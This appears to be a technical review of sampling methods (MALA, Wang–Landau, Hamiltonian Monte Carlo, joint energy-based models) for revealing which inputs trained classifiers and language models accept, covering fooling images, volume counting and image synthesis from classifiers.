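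The paper also charts samples from both groups, but its text gives no values for them and does not use them to diagnose what the network learned. The samples could not have added much information beyond the network's outputs. The network had only two possible inputs, one for each category of ball, and its two outputs already determined how often each input would appear in the samples.

This can be checked against published figures from a later model. In *A Computational Model of Infant Learning and Reasoning with Probabilities*, Shultz and Nobandegani (2021) combined the same kind of network with a simpler sampler, which proposes inputs at random without using the gradient. They called the system the Neural Probability Learner and Sampler (NPLS). In one simulation, the network gave outputs of 0.80 and 0.20 for two containers, and 77% of the samples came from the better one. The squared gaps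 from a target of 1 are 0.04 and 0.64, so at β = 2 the formula makes the better container e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable as the other, which also gives 77%.

The 77% is close to the 78% of infants who chose the better container in the experiment that this simulation modelled, but the agreement depends on β. The same network would choose the better container 65% of the time at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 10. The sampler can also misrepresent what the network learned. In another simulation, the outputs were 0.37 and 0.12, close to the true probabilities of 0.36 and 0.10. Rescaled to sum to one, those outputs would give the better container 76% of the samples, but it received only 68%. Most of the shortfall came from the formula for turning outputs into samples.

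Shultz and Nobandegani also found that networks without hidden units could learn two probabilities accurately if they trained for long enough. The difference between the two groups of simulated infants therefore seems to come from stopping training early rather than from lacking hidden units. With three or more probabilities, hidden units were necessary. Networks that could not add them learned only the average, such as 0.33 for probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

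### What the missing stages would look like

The exclusive-or task is simple enough that one can work out by hand some of what samples from successive stages would show. Before the first hidden unit is added, a linear output can only be a weighted sum of the two inputs plus a constant. The training grid has 25 points in each quadrant, so for any value of either input, half the points are positive and half are negative. Neither input alone predicts the category, and the best fit is an output of 0 everywhere. With the sigmoid output used in 2017, the error also has at least a local minimum there, because any small departure from 0 increases it.

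The squared gap from the target is then 0.25 at every point, so all inputs are equally probable and the samples spread evenly over the square. This even spread correctly shows that the network has learned nothing about the categories.

However, evenly spread samples do not show in which way the network has failed to learn. A network with an output of +0.5 everywhere, which would classify every input as positive with full confidence, would also produce them. Any network would produce them if β were close to zero. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to look at the outputs and keep β well above zero.

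The next stage depends on which hidden unit the network adds. A single hidden unit is enough for the network to output +0.5 wherever the two inputs differ by at least 0.4, and −0.5 elsewhere, although training might find another solution. The table compares such a network with the first stage and with a perfect final network, at β = 10.

| Network | Training points classified correctly | Samples in the positive quadrants | Share of the positive quadrants that the samples fill |
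|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden units, output 0 everywhere | 50 of 100, by guessing | 50% | 100% |
| One hidden unit, two corners accepted | 84 of 100 | 94% | 68% |
| Perfect solution | 100 of 100 | Over 99.9% | 100% |

The samples from the middle network look almost perfect one at a time, since 94% of them are genuine positive examples, but together they miss nearly a third of the positive area. The gap is obvious on a plot. Without a plot, an experimenter would need to know which examples to expect before noticing that some were missing.

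An increase in a network's confidence can also look like learning. Suppose that an early network already has the correct boundaries but outputs only +0.1 and −0.1. At β = 10, 88% of its samples would be positive. If training raised the outputs to +0.5 and −0.5, the figure would exceed 99.9% without any change in the boundaries. Raising β to 50 for the early network would remove the difference, because in this example the percentage depends on the product of β and the gap between the two outputs.

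In *Analyzing Cross-Connected Networks*, Shultz and Elman measured how much each unit in trained cascade-correlation networks contributed to the output on each training point. In the networks trained on the spirals, points on exactly opposite sides of the centre had similar patterns of contributions, even though they belonged to different spirals. They predicted that a network would learn such opposite points at about the same time. Samples drawn after each new hidden unit is added could test this. If they are right, any new stretch of one spiral should appear together with the opposite stretch of the other. A series of output plots would test the prediction just as well.

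Yu, Nobandegani and Shultz (2019), in *Neural Network Modeling of Learning to Actively Learn*, ran MALA during training, on images of handwritten digits as well as the two small tasks. But they used scores from a second network to sample inputs that would help the classifier improve, rather than examples of a category. They show one image, which the system generated as a useful example of a 5, and they needed another network to turn the sampled representation into a picture. The image is therefore weak evidence of which inputs the classifier itself would accept as a 5.

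For a network with two inputs, plotting its output over a grid takes less computation than sampling to find out what it accepts. A plot of 100 by 100 points takes 10,000 evaluations of the network and leaves no large region unexamined, while the spiral experiment drew 15,000 samples for each category. With ten inputs, even a coarse grid of ten values per input would need ten billion evaluations. Sampling could then become worthwhile, but random jumps, which could cross between the arms of the spirals, are much less likely to land in another accepted region when there are that many inputs. The 2017 and 2018 experiments provide no evidence about how well MALA would work in that case.

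## Counting what a network accepts in a high-dimensional input space

Almost all possible images of 28 by 28 pixels look like television static, so recognisable ones are hard for a sampler to find. The sampler also has to move between regions that are much further apart than the arms of the two spirals. The network may classify some of the static as belonging to the category, and an accurate sampler should then return it.

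### Sharpness against volume

Under Nobandegani and Shultz's distance definition, a network with one output makes the best input at most e^β times as probable as the worst. Suppose that recognisable members of a category fill a fraction r of the allowed inputs. Their share of the samples is largest when the network gives all of them the perfect output and everything else the worst one. The share is then

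r / (r + (1 − r)e^(−β))

which is never more than r e^β. At β = 10, the factor e^β is about 22,000, so with r = 10^−50 at most 2 samples in 10^46 would be recognisable. For half the samples to be recognisable, β would have to be at least ln(10^50), or about 115. Nobandegani and Shultz used values from 1 to 20.

A fraction as small as 10^−50 is realistic. For example, a black-and-white picture of 784 pixels could count as a recognisable 3 if enough of its pixels match one particular drawing of a 3.

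| Pixels that must match | Share of all pictures | Smallest β for half the samples |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | About 10^−46 | 106 |
| At least 80% | About 10^−67 | 155 |
| All | About 10^−236 | 543 |

Allowing a trillion different drawings of a 3 would lower each β by at most 28. But β has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, because r shrinks exponentially with that number.

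Giving the network one output per digit makes little difference. If the network places static in no category, only one output misses the target for a 3, and the factor is still e^β. If it confidently classifies the static as an 8, two outputs miss the target and the factor is e^(2β).

Raising β works only if the network gives static a worse output than it gives real members. Suppose it also gives the perfect output to one billionth of all static. With r = 10^−50, recognisable members make up at most 1 sample in 10^41, whatever β is. If the output for that static were +0.49 instead of +0.50, β would need to be about 940,000 for the two groups to appear equally often.

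The samples would accurately represent what the network accepts, but an experimenter would learn almost nothing from them about whether the network recognises cows by their legs or by the grass.

### A template hidden in noise

Tilting by the logit has no fixed limit like e^β, because logits can be as large as the weights make them. Its difficulty in many dimensions is easiest to see in a network whose logit is just a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x. Let the reference distribution be Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every dimension. The tilted density is then proportional to

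exp(w·x − |x|²/(2s²)) = exp(s²|w|²/2) · exp(−|x − s²w|²/(2s²))

The first factor on the right does not depend on x, so the samples follow a Gaussian of the same width as before, with its mean shifted from zero to s²w. The network's only effect is this shift, and the weights w act as a template for the category.

For a colour photograph with 150,528 dimensions, suppose s = 1 and w has length 10. The random part of each sample has a length of about √150,528, or 388, compared with 10 for the template. In a typical pixel, the template is about 2.6% as strong as the noise, so a single sample looks like static. The network still separates the samples from ordinary static easily. Their logits are around 100, while those of static from the reference distribution are around 0, both give or take 10. About 1 in 10^23 pictures from the reference distribution would reach 100.

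Averaging samples reveals the template, because the noise in an average of N samples shrinks by a factor of √N. The noise and the template are equally strong after about 1,500 samples, and the template is ten times stronger after 150,000. In a linear network, this is an indirect way to recover w, which can be read directly from the network. In a network that accepts cows facing either way, the average would blend the two directions into a picture that the network might not accept.

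The width of the reference distribution also affects how clear each sample looks. The ratio of template to noise is s|w|/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. With s = 10, the value Dai and colleagues used, the template would be 26% as strong as the noise instead of 2.6%, with no change to the network. Doubling every weight would also make the template look twice as strong, which is another way that growing confidence between checkpoints could be mistaken for learning.

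### Getting from one region to another

A real sampler, unlike the perfect one assumed so far, needs time to reach its target distribution, and how much depends on the distribution's shape. *Optimal scaling of discrete approximations to Langevin diffusions* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 1995) proved that, for a favourable class of shapes in n dimensions, the number of steps MALA needs grows as n^(1/3), while the number needed by a random walk that ignores the gradient grows in proportion to n. Going from 2 dimensions to 150,528 would multiply MALA's steps by about 42 and the random walk's by about 75,000. MALA is fastest when it accepts about 57.4% of its proposals, and is still fairly fast between 40% and 80%.

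The proof assumes that all dimensions are independent and share the same smooth distribution, and that the sampler starts from a typical input. The linear network above nearly meets these conditions, so MALA could sample it with little compute, but the samples would still look like static.

Roberts and Rosenthal warn that MALA's advantage over the random walk depends on the density being smooth. On a density with two flat levels and a jump between them, for example, MALA moves exactly like the random walk. The distance definition can produce nearly this shape, because a confident network has outputs close to +0.5 or −0.5 over most of the space.

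Separate regions are a worse problem than high dimension alone. In *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions*, Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon (2025) explain why moving between regions is typically exponentially hard for a sampler that takes small steps. To leave a region of high probability, the sampler has to make many moves in a row towards less probable inputs. It may reject any of these moves, but it always accepts a simple random step back towards the region. Steps also must be shorter in higher dimensions, so the crossing takes more of them.

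Suppose a category has two kinds of member, each spread around its own centre with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, and the centres differ by 1 in every pixel. With two pixels, 24% of each kind lie closer to the other kind's centre, and a sampler moves easily between the two kinds. With 784 pixels, the centres are 28 apart, and the fraction lying closer to the other centre falls to about 10^−44.

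In many dimensions, a long jump has to match the shape of the region it lands in almost exactly, even when the region's location is known, so the long jumps that probably helped on the two spirals do not solve the problem. Łatuszyński and colleagues consider jumps drawn from a Gaussian slightly wider than the target. If its variance is 1% too large, the time the sampler needs grows in proportion to 1.01^(n/2), where n is the number of dimensions. This is a factor of about 49 for 784 dimensions and 10^325 for 150,528.

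These results apply to samplers much like the one in the 2017 proposal. *On the Hardness of Sampling from Mixture Distributions via Langevin Dynamics* (2024) proves that Langevin dynamics, which is MALA without the accept-or-reject step, can miss parts of a mixture unless the number of steps grows exponentially with the dimension. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension* (2025) states that known lower bounds for distributions with several modes are also exponential in the dimension, so better algorithms cannot remove the problem in general.

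An experimenter can find more regions by starting many samplers in different places. But if no sampler crosses from one region to another, the share of samples in each region depends on where the samplers started, not on the network.

### Pictures of nothing that networks accept

Only testing can show whether trained networks accept static, but researchers have known since 2015 that they accept meaningless images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved images to raise AlexNet's confidence in a chosen category. The results, which they called fooling images, were patterns that no human would place in that category. According to *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025), the median confidence was 88.11% when a small network drew regular patterns, but only 21.59% when each pixel evolved separately.

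The second figure was low because the search was too short, not because AlexNet is hard to fool with raw static. Gupta and colleagues reran the experiment with the original budget of 8,000 queries per category and got a similar median, 25.89%. With 50,000 queries, the median rose to 99.91%.

A much simpler search starts from a black picture, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if confidence in the chosen category rises. After 50,000 attempts, the median confidence was 96.85% for AlexNet, 98.02% for the more recent ResNet-50, and 99.61% for ViT-B/16, which uses the transformer design found in language models. The search changed less than 4% of the picture in each case. The means for AlexNet and ResNet-50 were lower, at 75.42% and 79.53%, so the search failed for some categories.

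The search still succeeded after Gupta and colleagues trained the networks to put fooling images in a separate category. With up to 150,000 attempts, the medians were at least as high as before. However, the researchers retrained only the last layer, so the test does not show what retraining the whole network would achieve.

Newer image networks have the same weakness. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) applied the search to OpenCLIP and to DINOv3, a network trained on images without captions. These networks turn a picture into a list of numbers, and software compares these lists to judge how similar two items are. The search started from a white picture and changed it to bring its list as close as possible to that of a chosen category.

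The nearly blank picture matched its intended category better than the other 999 in 94.1% of cases for OpenCLIP and 85.8% for DINOv3. The search changed an average of 0.29% of the colour values for OpenCLIP and 0.61% for DINOv3. OpenCLIP's median similarity score was 0.335 for these pictures and 0.272 for real photographs of the same categories. Random dots did not have this effect, so the positions and colours of the dots must carry information that the network uses. A sampler that maximises only similarity would not favour the photographs.

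Images made by altering real photographs can also be unrecognisable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes altered images on which the original network stays 100% accurate. CLIP, used in place of a human judge, correctly classified only 24% of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 33% on ImageNet. With the same amount of random noise, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 61%, so the alterations removed more recognisable content than noise did.

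Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that high confidence occurs far from the training data in networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive sums unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions. An input moved outwards in a straight line eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between logits normally keep growing and the largest probability approaches 100%. The proof applies to tilted sampling with a wide Gaussian reference, which lets pixel values grow without limit, but not directly to ordinary images, whose pixels have a limited range.

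A search can show that a network accepts some static, but not how common such static is. Gupta and colleagues conclude from the ease of their search that such images are abundant, but a search that improves its score at every step can also reach very rare inputs. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) estimates the dimension of the accepted region by searching random flat slices of the input space for an input with a 50% probability of the chosen category. In a space of D dimensions, a random slice of d dimensions generally meets a flat region of k dimensions if d + k is at least D. The smallest d at which the search reliably succeeds therefore gives an estimate of D − k. Two networks trained separately on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. This method does not measure volume, however, and a region that extends in every direction can still fill a negligible share of the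 space.

### Counting the inputs at each output

The Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, can estimate volume itself. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used it to estimate how many of all possible images receive each logit. The algorithm divides the logits into bins and is designed to visit every bin equally often, however many images each contains.

If one bin holds a million times as many images as another, random changes to an image will lead into it about a million times as often. Accepting only one in a million of the moves from the smaller bin into the larger one restores the balance. The program doesn't know these numbers in advance, so it learns them as it goes:

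1. It sets the estimated log count S of every bin to zero.
2. It proposes a change to the current image. Leaving aside a correction for the way it makes proposals, it accepts with probability min{1, exp(S_old − S_new)}, which favours bins with low estimates.
3. It adds a fixed amount to S for the bin it is now in, which makes that bin less attractive.
4. When it has visited all bins about equally often, it halves the fixed amount and starts counting visits again.

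As the additions shrink, S should settle at the true log count plus a constant. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same algorithm to count settings of a network's weights instead of inputs.

The original algorithm proposed changes at random, which made it too slow for images. On a network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, it spent 60 million steps, or about ten days, between logits of −55 and −53. Liu and colleagues used the network's gradient to propose pixel changes likely to lead to a less visited bin. This version covered the range from −55 to 18 within two rounds. The acceptance rule corrects for the use of the gradient, so in principle the gradient affects only the speed.

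In a test on black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels, the sampled counts matched the true counts almost exactly. The true counts were known from running the network on every possible image, which was feasible because there are only 2^25, or about 34 million, of them.

The main experiment used greyscale images of 784 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, which makes about 10^1888 possible images. The network classified 97.8% of test digits correctly. Positive logits meant 1 and negative logits meant 0. The number of possible images peaked at a logit of about −55, whereas Liu and colleagues had expected most images to have a logit near zero, where uncertainty is greatest. Real digits had logits between −20 and 12, so the network classified ordinary static as a 0 with more confidence than any real 0.

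No value of β can help in this case, because the distance definition would rank static above real 0s, and raising β would only favor static more. For 1s, the network ranks static last, but static fills far more of the input space. Liu and colleagues estimated that images at a logit of −20 are e^2000 times rarer than those at the most common logit, and the counts fell further as the logit rose. If that is right, β would have to exceed 2,000 before half the samples for "1" were images that the network classifies as a 1.

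The largest reported figure, that images at a logit of 18 are e^5500 times rarer than those at the peak, cannot be right. There are only 256^784, or about e^4347, possible images, so a bin containing even one image cannot be rarer than the peak by more than that factor. The estimates must have drifted at the upper end, and the figure of e^2000, though possible, may also be wrong. The check on 34 million images could not have revealed errors this large.

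The counts do not distinguish recognisable images from unrecognisable ones, so Liu and colleagues drew 200 images from each five-logit range and looked at those from the strongly positive and strongly negative ranges. They found no recognisable digits, even at outputs that real digits receive. If the 200 images in a range are independent, this means recognisable digits probably make up less than about 1.5% of that range. The true share is presumably far smaller, but a sample of hundreds of images is too small to show that.

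More of the images had black backgrounds as the logit rose. Liu and colleagues suggested that the network relies heavily on the background, though they called for more rigorous tests.

A sampler can visit all logits equally and still cover the images within a bin unevenly. Two groups of images can have the same logit but be separated by a barrier, and the sampler may stay in one group. Liu and colleagues give no proof that their combined algorithm converges, and they drew no conclusions from a run on a larger network, ResNet-18, that was still converging. Łatuszyński and colleagues report that a parallel version of Wang–Landau scaled very poorly with dimension on a test mixture.

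### Different networks under the same sampler

If the sampler caused the missing digits, it should fail on other networks too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, ran the same kind of sampler on several networks and had people score each image from 0 to 1 for how much it looked like the digit 1. The table gives each network's score on real digits, out of 100, and describes the images that received high logits for "1".

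| Network | Score on real 0s and 1s | Images with high logits for "1" |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.81 | Static on a black background |
| Fully connected network | 100.00 | 0s with light and dark reversed |
| ResNet trained with added noise | 100.00 | Noisy but recognisable 1s |
| ResNet trained to generate 1s | 99.99 | Clear 1s with little variety |

The networks score almost identically on real digits, but their samples are completely different. The sampler could find recognisable digits when a network ranked them highly enough, so their absence from the convolutional network's samples is good evidence that this network does not. This is probably the best support so far for the idea that category samples can reveal things about a network that its accuracy does not show.

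The reversed 0s make sense for a network that only had to separate 0s from 1s. A bright centre inside a dark ring is strong evidence against a 0, and the network never had to learn what else a 1 looks like. The ResNet trained with added noise may have improved as much because it learned about static as because it learned about digits, since the noise trained it on images closer to those that fill most of the input space.

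To summarise a network in one number, Liu and colleagues combined the people's scores with the estimated counts:

precision(λ) = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), summed over all logits z of at least λ

Here ρ(z) is the number of images with logit z, and r(z) is their average score. The precision is the share of all images above the threshold λ that look like the category. Because ρ(z) changes steeply, one bin usually outweighs all the others, and the precision is close to the score of that bin. Errors in the counts therefore usually have little effect on the precision, as long as they do not change which bin is the largest.

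For the convolutional network, precision was almost zero at every threshold. It was also almost zero for a ResNet that distinguished aeroplanes from cars in small photographs with 93.34% accuracy. The procedure could not easily do without people, because a standard automatic measure of image quality gave the convolutional network's static about the same score as another network's recognisable 1s.

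### Counting texts

The same approach works for text, where each position holds a token (a word piece) from a fixed list. A language model assigns a probability to any sequence of tokens, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is higher for less probable sequences. In a 2024 version of the OmniInput paper, Liu and colleagues checked the approach on a task with 10^8 possible inputs, few enough to enumerate, and then sampled from GPT-2, an early language model.

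GPT-2's precision was rated high for sequences of 25 tokens and low for sequences of 100. However, the short sequences examined had negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) from 2 to 4 per token, and the long ones from 4 to 5. The comparison therefore cannot show whether precision fell because the longer sequences had more dimensions or because they were less probable per token. The most probable texts were not the most sensible, since samples at very low NLLs mostly repeated a phrase such as "grocery stores".

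*MODEL-DIFF* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the counts to compare two language models. The method samples texts to which the first model gives a low negative log-likelihood (NLL), measures how the second model's NLL differs on them, and then repeats this with the models swapped. The true number of texts to which both models give a low NLL is the same whichever model supplied the samples, so the method uses these texts to put the two sets of counts on the same scale.

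There are only 10^8 sequences of eight digits, so Liu and colleagues could check the estimates against a full count. They sorted the sequences into four groups by which model supplied them and which model gave the lower NLL. The estimated group sizes were in the ratio 1.00 : 0.75 : 0.55 : 0.75, and the true ratio was 1.00 : 0.72 : 0.56 : 0.73. Without reweighting, ordinary MCMC samples did not reproduce the true distribution, because they over-represent the most probable sequences.

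The small and medium versions of GPT-2 each had texts in their own low range to which the other assigned a lower probability. The medium model had 1.03 times as many of these texts as the small one at 25 tokens, and about 30 times as many at 100 tokens. Small differences at each position can multiply over a long text, but a constant advantage does not explain both results. A model with 3.5% more acceptable choices at each position would accept about 30 times as many texts of 100 tokens, but it would also accept 2.4 times as many texts of 25 tokens.

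A model that accepts more texts does not necessarily accept better ones. Liu and colleagues had people rate some of the 25-token texts on which the small and medium models disagreed. Precision was similar, at 0.56 for the small model and 0.58 for the medium one, but relative recall, which reflects how many good texts a model covers, was 0.32 for the small model and 0.57 for the medium one.

Another test compared the small model with a copy whose weights had been changed slightly at random. The original gave a lower NLL to almost all the texts, including those supplied by the copy. By contrast, when two models had been trained separately, each assigned lower probability to the other's texts. Two checkpoints of one model, like the original and its copy, share much of their history, so Model-diff could be used to count the texts that become more or less probable between them. People would still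 have to read the samples to find out what kinds of text these were.

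## Sampling image classifiers with hand-built constraints

Researchers can get recognisable pictures from an image classifier without using a second network to supply realism, either by adding a simple rule to the search, such as a preference for smooth images, or by training the classifier differently. Both methods usually give far better pictures than an unaided search, but they also influence what appears in them.

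### Samples from AlexNet

Dai and colleagues sampled AlexNet's categories by tilting Gaussian noise with each category's logit. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an MCMC method that treats the image as a ball rolling over a landscape. The height of the landscape is

U(x) = −f_y(x) + |x|²/(2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the reference noise, so the most probable images lie at the bottom of the valleys. Each iteration gives the ball a random push and follows its path for a fixed number of small steps. MALA draws new noise at every step, so it changes direction more often and usually covers less ground.

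For each AlexNet picture, Dai and colleagues started from an image of zeros and ran 500 iterations of 50 steps, which took about 12 minutes. They describe the results, which include starfish, as meaningful and varied. They measured neither quality and did not ask other people to identify the pictures.

The published settings suggest that the AlexNet runs were too short. With a step size of 0.000003 and a mass of 0.00001 for the ball, each random push moves a pixel by about 0.05 units. After 500 pushes, a pixel has typically moved about 1 unit from its starting value, but σ was 10. Moving 10 units would take about 45,000 iterations, or 18 hours per picture. The AlexNet pictures therefore come from early in runs that started at a blank image, and they cannot show how common each kind of starfish is under the tilted distribution. The settings for LeNet, a small digit classifier, were more suitable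 because each push moved a pixel by about 1 unit and the runs started from noise of the right width.

### One peak instead of a spread

Activation maximisation looks for the single best input. In a survey of the method, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write it and sampling as versions of the same update:

new x = x + ε₁ ∇log p(y|x) + ε₂ ∇log p(x) + ε₃ ξ

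Here ξ is random noise. The ε₁ term moves the image towards the category, the ε₂ term moves it towards plausible images, and the ε₃ term spreads the results out. A sampler needs ε₁ and ε₂ to be equal and small, and ε₃² to be twice their value. Activation maximisation sets ε₃ to zero. It may also set ε₂ to zero, or replace the ε₂ term with a hand-built rule that blurs the image, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifts the image slightly between steps.

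In many dimensions, the peak of the density looks nothing like a typical sample. For the linear network described earlier, whose samples are a template of length 10 obscured by noise of length 388, activation maximisation with a Gaussian prior returns the template without noise. The density at that point is about e^75,000 times that of a typical sample, but a sampler would practically never visit it, because vastly more images lie farther from the peak.

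Nguyen and colleagues show that searching CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, for "bell pepper" without a hand-built rule gives unrecognisable fine-grained patterns. Adding a rule produces the shiny green skin of a pepper, but often as several pieces scattered around the image. The network may never have learned the shape of a whole pepper, or the search may keep adding pieces because each one raises the score. Comparing the network's scores for photographs of whole peppers with its scores for the same photographs cut up and rearranged would help to separate these explanations. Searches from different random starts often end at similar pictures, so a lack of variety does not show that the network accepts only one kind of pepper.

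The resulting image also depends on which score the search raises. In the blog post *Classifiers as generators*, a search for a handwritten 0 raised the network's probability to 99.9% but produced an unrecognisable image. Raising the logit together with log S(x), where S(x) is the sum of the exponentiated logits, produced a somewhat recognisable 0. The post explains this by treating S(x) as an estimate of how realistic an image is. But ordinary training does not make S(x) an accurate estimate, and one image from each search is little evidence that it was accurate here.

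### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training finds the small change to each training image that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) allowed changes of length up to 3 on ImageNet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 3 spread evenly over the image shifts each colour value by about 2 of 256 shades. A classifier trained this way cannot rely on very faint patterns, so a search has to make visible changes to raise a category's probability.

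Santurkar and colleagues generated each picture by fitting a Gaussian distribution to real images of the category and drawing a blurry starting image from it. They then adjusted the image in 60 steps to raise the category's probability, keeping it within a distance of 40 from the start, or about 26 shades per colour value.

The generated pictures were scored with the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The Inception Score uses a separate classifier and is higher when the classifier labels the pictures confidently and they cover many categories. FID compares the features of generated pictures with those of real ones, and a lower score is better.

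| Images | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Real training images | 331.9 | Not given |

Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to how they generated the images. Images optimised to raise one classifier's confidence often raise another's, so a second classifier's score is not independent evidence of image quality. Their own classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, which shows that a network can produce realistic samples and still misclassify most photographs.

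The starting images contain information about the category. If most photographs of a category have sky at the top, the starting image will tend to be blue there before the search begins. Blue sky in the finished picture would then be weak evidence that the classifier uses sky. Using the same starting images for every category would remove this problem.

One of their failures is more informative for diagnosis. They trained a classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, this time limiting the change to each pixel separately, and then altered photographs of zebras to raise the probability of "horse". The results were not plausible horses, and Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky. Each search started from a photograph of a zebra and had no rule favouring sky, so the classifier is the likely source of the change. The samples suggested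 this association without anyone having to suspect it in advance. Santurkar and colleagues do not report replacing the sky in real photographs of horses, which would have tested the diagnosis.

These pictures show what the adversarially trained classifier has learned. An ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs may use different features, so the pictures are weak evidence about its checkpoints.

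### Classifiers trained on their own samples

A classifier can also learn to reject unrealistic images that it would otherwise accept. Jin, Lazarow and Tu (2017), in *Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets*, trained a classifier, searched for new images that it accepted as positive, added these to the training set as negative examples, and repeated the process. This automates what Lewis did by hand with melodies and textures. As the generated images become more like real ones, labelling them as negative can make the classifier worse, so Jin and colleagues recommend using accuracy on held-out images to decide when to stop.

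Grathwohl and colleagues applied a similar idea to the density S(x). They called the result a joint energy-based model, because one set of logits describes both the categories and how common each image is. One training step works as follows:

1. The program calculates the ordinary classification loss on a batch of labelled images.
2. It takes a generated image from a store of 10,000, or starts from fresh noise 5% of the time.
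3. It moves this image 20 steps up the gradient of log S(x), adding a little noise each time.
4. It adjusts the weights to improve classification, to raise log S(x) at the real images and to lower it at the generated one.
5. It puts the generated image back in the store.

With this training, adding an arbitrary function to all the logits does change the objective. On CIFAR-10, the joint model classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network. In a search from noise for images with more than a 90% probability of "car", the ordinary network's images were unstructured noise, while the joint model's had visible features of cars.

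The sampler was far from exact. For steps of this size, the noise should have a standard deviation of about 1.4, but Grathwohl and colleagues used 0.01, because correctly scaled noise would have drowned out the gradient. With so little noise, the sampler behaves roughly as if the log density were multiplied by 20,000, which makes it much closer to activation maximisation than to sampling.

The length of a run also affects the images it produces. With a 5% chance of restarting at each visit, an image typically receives about 400 steps before noise replaces it. Training corrects S(x) mainly at images that such runs reach, so good pictures after 400 steps do not guarantee good ones after a million. Nijkamp and colleagues, whose training method the joint model builds on, described their own short runs as "non-convergent" in a 2019 title. Grathwohl and colleagues do not report samples from converged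 runs, but during training they saw that images almost always looked like frogs early in a run and like cars later on. Someone who stopped every run early might conclude that the network had learned mostly about frogs.

Selection can also mislead. The reported Inception Score of 8.76 for category samples on CIFAR-10 covers only the 10% of images with the highest class probabilities, pooled from five points late in training. Unfiltered images from the last checkpoint alone scored 7.82. A study of checkpoints would need the unfiltered images from each one separately.

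Grathwohl and colleagues also report that their models regularly diverged during training, sometimes because one stored image had such an extreme score that it dominated the update. They often restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a different random seed, and late in training they raised the number of sampling steps from 20 to 40. Starting each sampling run from fresh noise was more stable but needed at least 80 steps per update, and even these models eventually diverged. Samples from successive checkpoints would therefore be harder to compare, since they might differ because of a restart or a new sampler setting.

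Later researchers have mostly tried to fix these problems. *No MCMC for me* (2020) replaced the sampler with a generator trained alongside the classifier. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) found that the original method gave the most jagged density of the models it compared, and added a training method that smooths it. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) searched for altered images that the model gives a low density, and trained the model to raise their density towards that of the originals. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also added adversarial training to joint models. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), researchers have tested joint models almost exclusively on images.

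The most useful follow-up for diagnosis is *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), in which Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues varied the training objective while keeping the network design and data fixed. They trained 11 networks, ranging from purely discriminative to purely generative, and tested them on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The best networks with mixed objectives chose the shape almost 70% of the time, compared with about 96% for people.

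They then applied a Langevin sampler to the same images. Sampling made the shape more likely to win for networks with at least 30% generative weight in their training, but had almost no effect for the purely discriminative network. The sampler was the same, so the difference came from what the networks had learned. This supports using samples to compare networks, but it also means a clear shape in a joint model's samples is not evidence that an ordinary classifier uses shape.

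For ImageNet, Chang Ortega and colleagues trained the networks on compressed codes from a pretrained autoencoder, a network that encodes and reconstructs images, because training on pixels would have taken too much computation. The autoencoder may have contributed some of the realism, but it does not explain the mixed networks' whole advantage, because on its own it matched human judgements less well than they did.

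### Building an image from layers

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) obtained detailed pictures from networks without retraining them. They used CLIP, which turns images and captions into lists of 512 numbers and gives similar lists to an image and a caption that match. To generate "a volcanic eruption in Iceland", they changed an image until its list was as similar as possible to the caption's.

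Their main addition was to write the image as a sum of layers:

image = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

P_r is a layer of r by r pixels, which the program enlarges to full size and adds to the other layers. The 1×1 layer adds one colour to the whole picture, and the 224×224 layer has a separate value for every pixel. All the layers change together, and the tanh function keeps the final values between 0 and 1.

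The layers change how quickly the search builds different patterns, but they do not rule out any image, because the 224×224 layer could produce static by itself. The single value in the 1×1 layer affects all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of the effects on all of them. If every pixel should become slightly brighter, one step in this layer brightens the picture 50,176 times as much as the same step in the 224×224 layer. A fine pattern of light and dark gets no such boost, because its effects cancel when added. The search therefore builds broad shapes quickly and fine patterns slowly, and Fort and Whitaker stop it after 100 steps.

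At each step, the program makes 32 copies of the picture, shifts each by up to 56 pixels in any direction, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. It uses a larger canvas of 336×336 pixels so that the shifts never run over the edge. A pattern that works only at one exact position helps few of the copies, so the averaged gradient does little to strengthen it. The program also averages over three CLIP models, although Fort and Whitaker found that this improved the pictures only slightly.

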